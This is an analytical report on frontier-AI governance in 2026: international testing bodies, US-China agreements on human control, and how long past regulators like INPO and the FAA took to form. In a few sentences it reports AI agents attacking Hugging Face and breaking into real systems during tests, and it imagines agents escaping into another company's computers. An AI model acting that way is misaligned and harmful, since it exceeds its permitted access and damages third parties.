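The June order made American leadership less attractive to other governments. Tanner and colleagues report from a discussion in July that many of the countries in Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI, have asked for reassurance that they will keep their access to frontier models. Britain depends on this access too, because it has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. Dependence gives these governments a reason to join a US-led body, where they might get some warning of the next cut-off, but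 also a reason not to give Washington more control than it already has.

The source of funding adds to the distrust. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards. A British official, for example, would have to explain to Parliament why OpenAI and Google had helped pay for a test that their own models passed. The specialists propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start, which is a sensible and inexpensive step.

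A seat on the board would not guarantee an ally access to secret information, though. Under Trump's June order, the NSA decides in secret which models count as dangerous, so an allied board member without the right clearance would have to vote on standards without seeing the evidence. Other countries are also cautious about sharing information. According to Telecompaper, the British amendments would limit international sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would exclude Japan and South Korea, two of the most capable allies in AI.

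China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an alternative in 2025, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to set it up. China presents it as a way for countries to build their own AI without asking permission from an exclusive club. Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the organization was more for show than a source of clear commitments.

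It could still make a US-led body harder to form. Many governments use cheap Chinese models at home and may not want to join a coalition that Amodei would exclude China from. Some of the speakers also worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation together would divide AI governance into two camps.

The United Nations includes both camps, and all 193 members could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. But the UN's scientific panel deliberately made no policy recommendations, and the US representative talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. This suggests a simpler obstacle, which is that a US-led testing body needs a US government that wants to lead it. The Trump administration had not yet agreed on a testing body for its own country.

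### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful even if neither country trusts the other's tests. For example, if an American developer's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese company's computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack.

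Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

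That omission matters because an unwritten promise is easy to reinterpret. It isn't clear whether "involved" means that a person must approve each strike or only supervise the system that chooses them. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, which the White House published, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. As reported, neither the September nor the November agreement provides for testing models before release.

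Britain will try to get both countries into a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and independent experts check how developers manage them. UK AISI will publish details of new standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise. But UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so it may have little to share about the most sensitive models.

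Burnham admits that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). UK AISI had written to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

### Whether the US market could set the standard

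If negotiation is this slow, the United States might do better to set a strict standard at home and let it spread. Kahn compares this to US drug approvals. Drug companies design their trials to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because they need access to the American market. A compulsory version of Hassabis's plan could work the same way, since most developers would want to sell in the United States and few countries could test a frontier model themselves.

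The EU's experience gives this some support. Developers released 89 per cent of models there without delay compared with the United States, despite the AI Act, according to research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that Smith cites. They delayed or withheld the other 11 per cent. The figure for Britain, which has no frontier AI law, was 7 per cent, so the Act is unlikely to explain all of the EU delays. However, the EU's power to fine developers was new, and companies may become more cautious once the EU has used it.

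Foreign regulators trust the FDA partly because they can read much of the evidence behind its decisions, and because a drug that is safe for Americans is usually safe for Canadians. Other governments could not read the evidence from a classified cyber test, and a result that held for the US might not hold for them. Lutnick's order against Fable 5, for example, applied only to foreigners. If a model passed an American test, another government might learn only that Washington was willing to export it, not that it was safe for that government's own power stations.

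As Kahn pointed out, market pressure also doesn't affect models that a government builds for its own use. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the United States is unlikely to offer its military systems for inspection. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Only an agreement between governments could cover military models, and the closest to one is the promise Bessent described in November.

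## How long comparable bodies in finance, energy and aviation took to form

By early December 2026, the United States still had no standing body with legal power to make AI developers submit their models for testing, just over three and a half years after Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took about as long to form. President Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. Measured from the companies' proposals of June and July 2026, the wait for an AI body was only about six months.

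The table gives the dates for the IAEA and four American bodies that supporters of AI regulation often cite. Choosing the first serious proposal for each takes some judgement, because most had forerunners.

| Body | What prompted it | First serious proposal | Began work | Gained legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Association of Securities Dealers (now part of FINRA) | Stock market crash of 1929 | 1933 | 1939 | 1939, under an act of 1938 |
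| NERC (electricity grid) | Blackout of November 1965 | 1967 | 1968 | Act of 2005, after the 2003 blackout; first binding standards in 2007 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | April–May 1979 | December 1979 | Never |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Mid-air collision of June 1956 | May 1957 | December 1958 | Act of August 1958 |
| IAEA | Nuclear weapons and the arms race | December 1953 | 1957 | 1957; wider duty to accept inspections from 1970 |

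The time from proposal to starting work ranged from about eight months for INPO to six years for the securities dealers' body. Gaining legal force could take far longer. NERC, the electricity grid's reliability body, went without it for 37 years. CAISI began as a voluntary tester in 2023, the year of Altman's testimony, so frontier AI already has roughly what the grid had in 1968, a voluntary body without legal force.

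### Three slow starts

Securities dealers agreed on rules quickly, but the rules then lost their legal basis. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration invited industries to write their own codes of conduct, and a committee of investment bankers took on writing one for dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges. About 2,200 dealers approved the plan and only 44 objected, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*. Federal officials wanted tougher punishments than the industry did, but they reached a general agreement within six months. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes.

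The committee announced that July that it would continue in another form, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Key to FINRA Documents* (2024). Congress provided a new legal basis with the Maloney Act of 1938, and the SEC registered the first dealers' association around August 1939 (Maloney, 1939). Membership was optional, and about 1,000 of the 5,785 registered dealers were not members in 1962. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

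A 1965 blackout that began in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people. Federal investigators recommended voluntary measures to make the grid more reliable, and NERC's early members could ignore its standards. As Mitch and colleagues recount, some companies did not fully follow the standards, and NERC eventually asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress granted that power two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

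The IAEA took longer to create than its dates suggest. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, 11 years before the agency was founded, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Most countries had no general duty to accept IAEA inspections until they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar agency for AI and acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to build.

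### What the fast cases shared

The FAA formed quickly because officials had a plan ready. Eisenhower appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study aviation facilities in February 1956, four months before two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people on board. In May 1957 Curtis recommended creating an independent aviation agency by 1959, but Congress did not act until prompted by two more collisions within a month of each other in 1958, according to *Air Law*, a Michigan Law Review article on the resulting statute.

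The chairmen of the relevant House and Senate panels introduced their bills the day after the second of those collisions, according to the encyclopedia article *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*. Eisenhower signed the law three months later, and the agency began operations on 31 December, according to the FAA's *Brief History*. The agency took over the work of an existing aviation authority.

INPO had no such plan to draw on. The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979. William Lee, INPO's first chairman, later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that he and other executives had seen the need for a new body that April and May. He said they had wrongly "equated safety with compliance with regulation", according to the agency's transcript of the meeting, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). In autumn 1979,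 a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and INPO opened two months later.

When Lee spoke in March 1980, INPO had an $11 million budget and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from power companies, and its first inspections were only pilots. An AI body could open just as quickly and still need years to learn to test models well.

The nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to police one another. Federal law made every reactor owner liable for part of the damages from a serious accident at any plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that after Three Mile Island the operators realised they were in effect one another's insurers. They also feared for nuclear power as a whole, which Selby, who ran a Michigan power company, described in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* as "on trial, probably for its life".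 Selby expected INPO membership to become a condition of a new insurance scheme, so that companies could decline to join only if they could do without that insurance.

Industries also moved faster when they expected government to act if they did not. In 1967 federal regulators asked Congress for powers over the grid's reliability. The bill failed, but the power companies founded NERC the next year. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. Thomas makes the same point about AI, arguing that without pressure, a self-regulatory body serves its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stopping.

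INPO shows how much a private body can do with that kind of support. Each year its president meets privately with the chief executives of the nuclear power companies and reveals every site's safety grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can suspend or revoke a plant's licence.

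### Whether it takes a disaster

All five bodies followed a shock of some kind, but AI would not necessarily need a catastrophe to get a regulator. The best precedent is in aviation, where Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 because the industry's own leaders asked for it. They believed that aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The Commerce Department began to license pilots and certify aircraft more than 30 years before the FAA existed. Fatal accidents were routine at the time, so the danger was obvious, but the FAA does not attribute the act to any single disaster.

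AI developers also asked for federal rules in 2026, but they had less to gain commercially than the early airlines, which had to persuade a nervous public to fly. OpenAI and Google already had plenty of customers.

Mitch and colleagues found other rules that were adopted before a disaster. For example, the federal government made high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against theft and sabotage, partly because more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one. But the legal authority for those rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. Congress may find it easier to let safety rules lapse when nobody sees the accidents they prevented. ARI's proposal carries this risk because its AI regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

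A disaster doesn't guarantee a good regulator either. The 1965 blackout led only to voluntary standards. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Congress passed a law the following year and tanker safety improved. But after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, the commission on the disaster pointed out that government and industry had done too little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling. The testing order of June 2026 has a similar gap. Mythos's hacking capabilities had alarmed the White House, and the order covers hacking but not biological weapons.

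The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a disaster can speed up the adoption of an existing plan, as happened with the FAA in 1958. The AI proposals of 2026 could serve the same purpose as the Curtis report. If so, it matters a good deal whether they settle the details of appeals, funding and enforcement before an emergency.

### Lessons from other compliance regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared rules that make companies protect dangerous sites and sensitive data, in industries including nuclear power, health care and payment cards. They concluded that such a regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Regimes that were weak in any of these had more gaps in security.

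Companies' own assurances were a poor substitute for inspections. The Defense Department used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts. Google's plan has the same weakness as the old system, because it would rely on developers' own declarations between yearly audits.

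A shortage of inspectors can also undermine strict rules. The office that enforces the federal health privacy law lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose substantially. A federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved. These cases lend some support to Sacks's warning about queues at an AI regulator, and the danger is greater if companies or agencies can bypass the queue.

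The record does not clearly show whether government or industry writes better rules. Industry-written cybersecurity standards for the electricity grid left out some recognised good practices, while the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The researchers had too little public data to say which kind of regime produced the best security. They also studied security practices, which are easier to inspect than the abilities of an AI model.

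### How far frontier AI met these conditions

Frontier AI had produced alarming incidents by late 2026, but none comparable to the Grand Canyon collision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. These events brought calls for slower development and a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress did not pass a bill in three months, as it did after the collisions of 1958.

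There were few enough AI developers for peer pressure like INPO's to work. Six companies signed the September accord, compared with the 26 that ran American nuclear plants in 2011. But the AI developers were not liable for harm from one another's models. If a Meta model helped someone carry out an attack, OpenAI would not have to pay any of the damages and might gain customers. The June freeze gave developers some reason to care about one another's safety, because officials delayed GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline, though Google lost nothing. Congress could create a stronger common interest by making every frontier developer pay part of the damages from a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as it did with reactor owners.

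The threat of stricter law was real but inconsistent. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model offline, but Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and his draft order for an industry regulator had stalled. The threat becomes more credible in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump could veto a bill.

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their planned standards authority on schedule, it will open six to nine months after Hassabis published his proposal, about as fast as INPO formed. But the nuclear operators behind INPO already answered to a regulator that could close their plants.

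### Why the comparison may mislead

The table lists five bodies that exist and leaves out proposals that failed and schemes that collapsed. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. It ended the programme as a failure in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. Electricity companies that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash followed their own voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. A fuller list would probably make successful regulation look slower and less likely, and include more voluntary schemes that delayed binding rules without preventing harm.

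The older technologies also changed more slowly. INPO could inspect each nuclear site every two years because most of the equipment would still be there on the next visit. AI models change much faster, as Moonshot's progress in the eight months before Kimi K3 showed. The FAA opened 19 months after the first serious proposal for it. If an American testing body took as long, counting from June 2026, it would open in January 2028.
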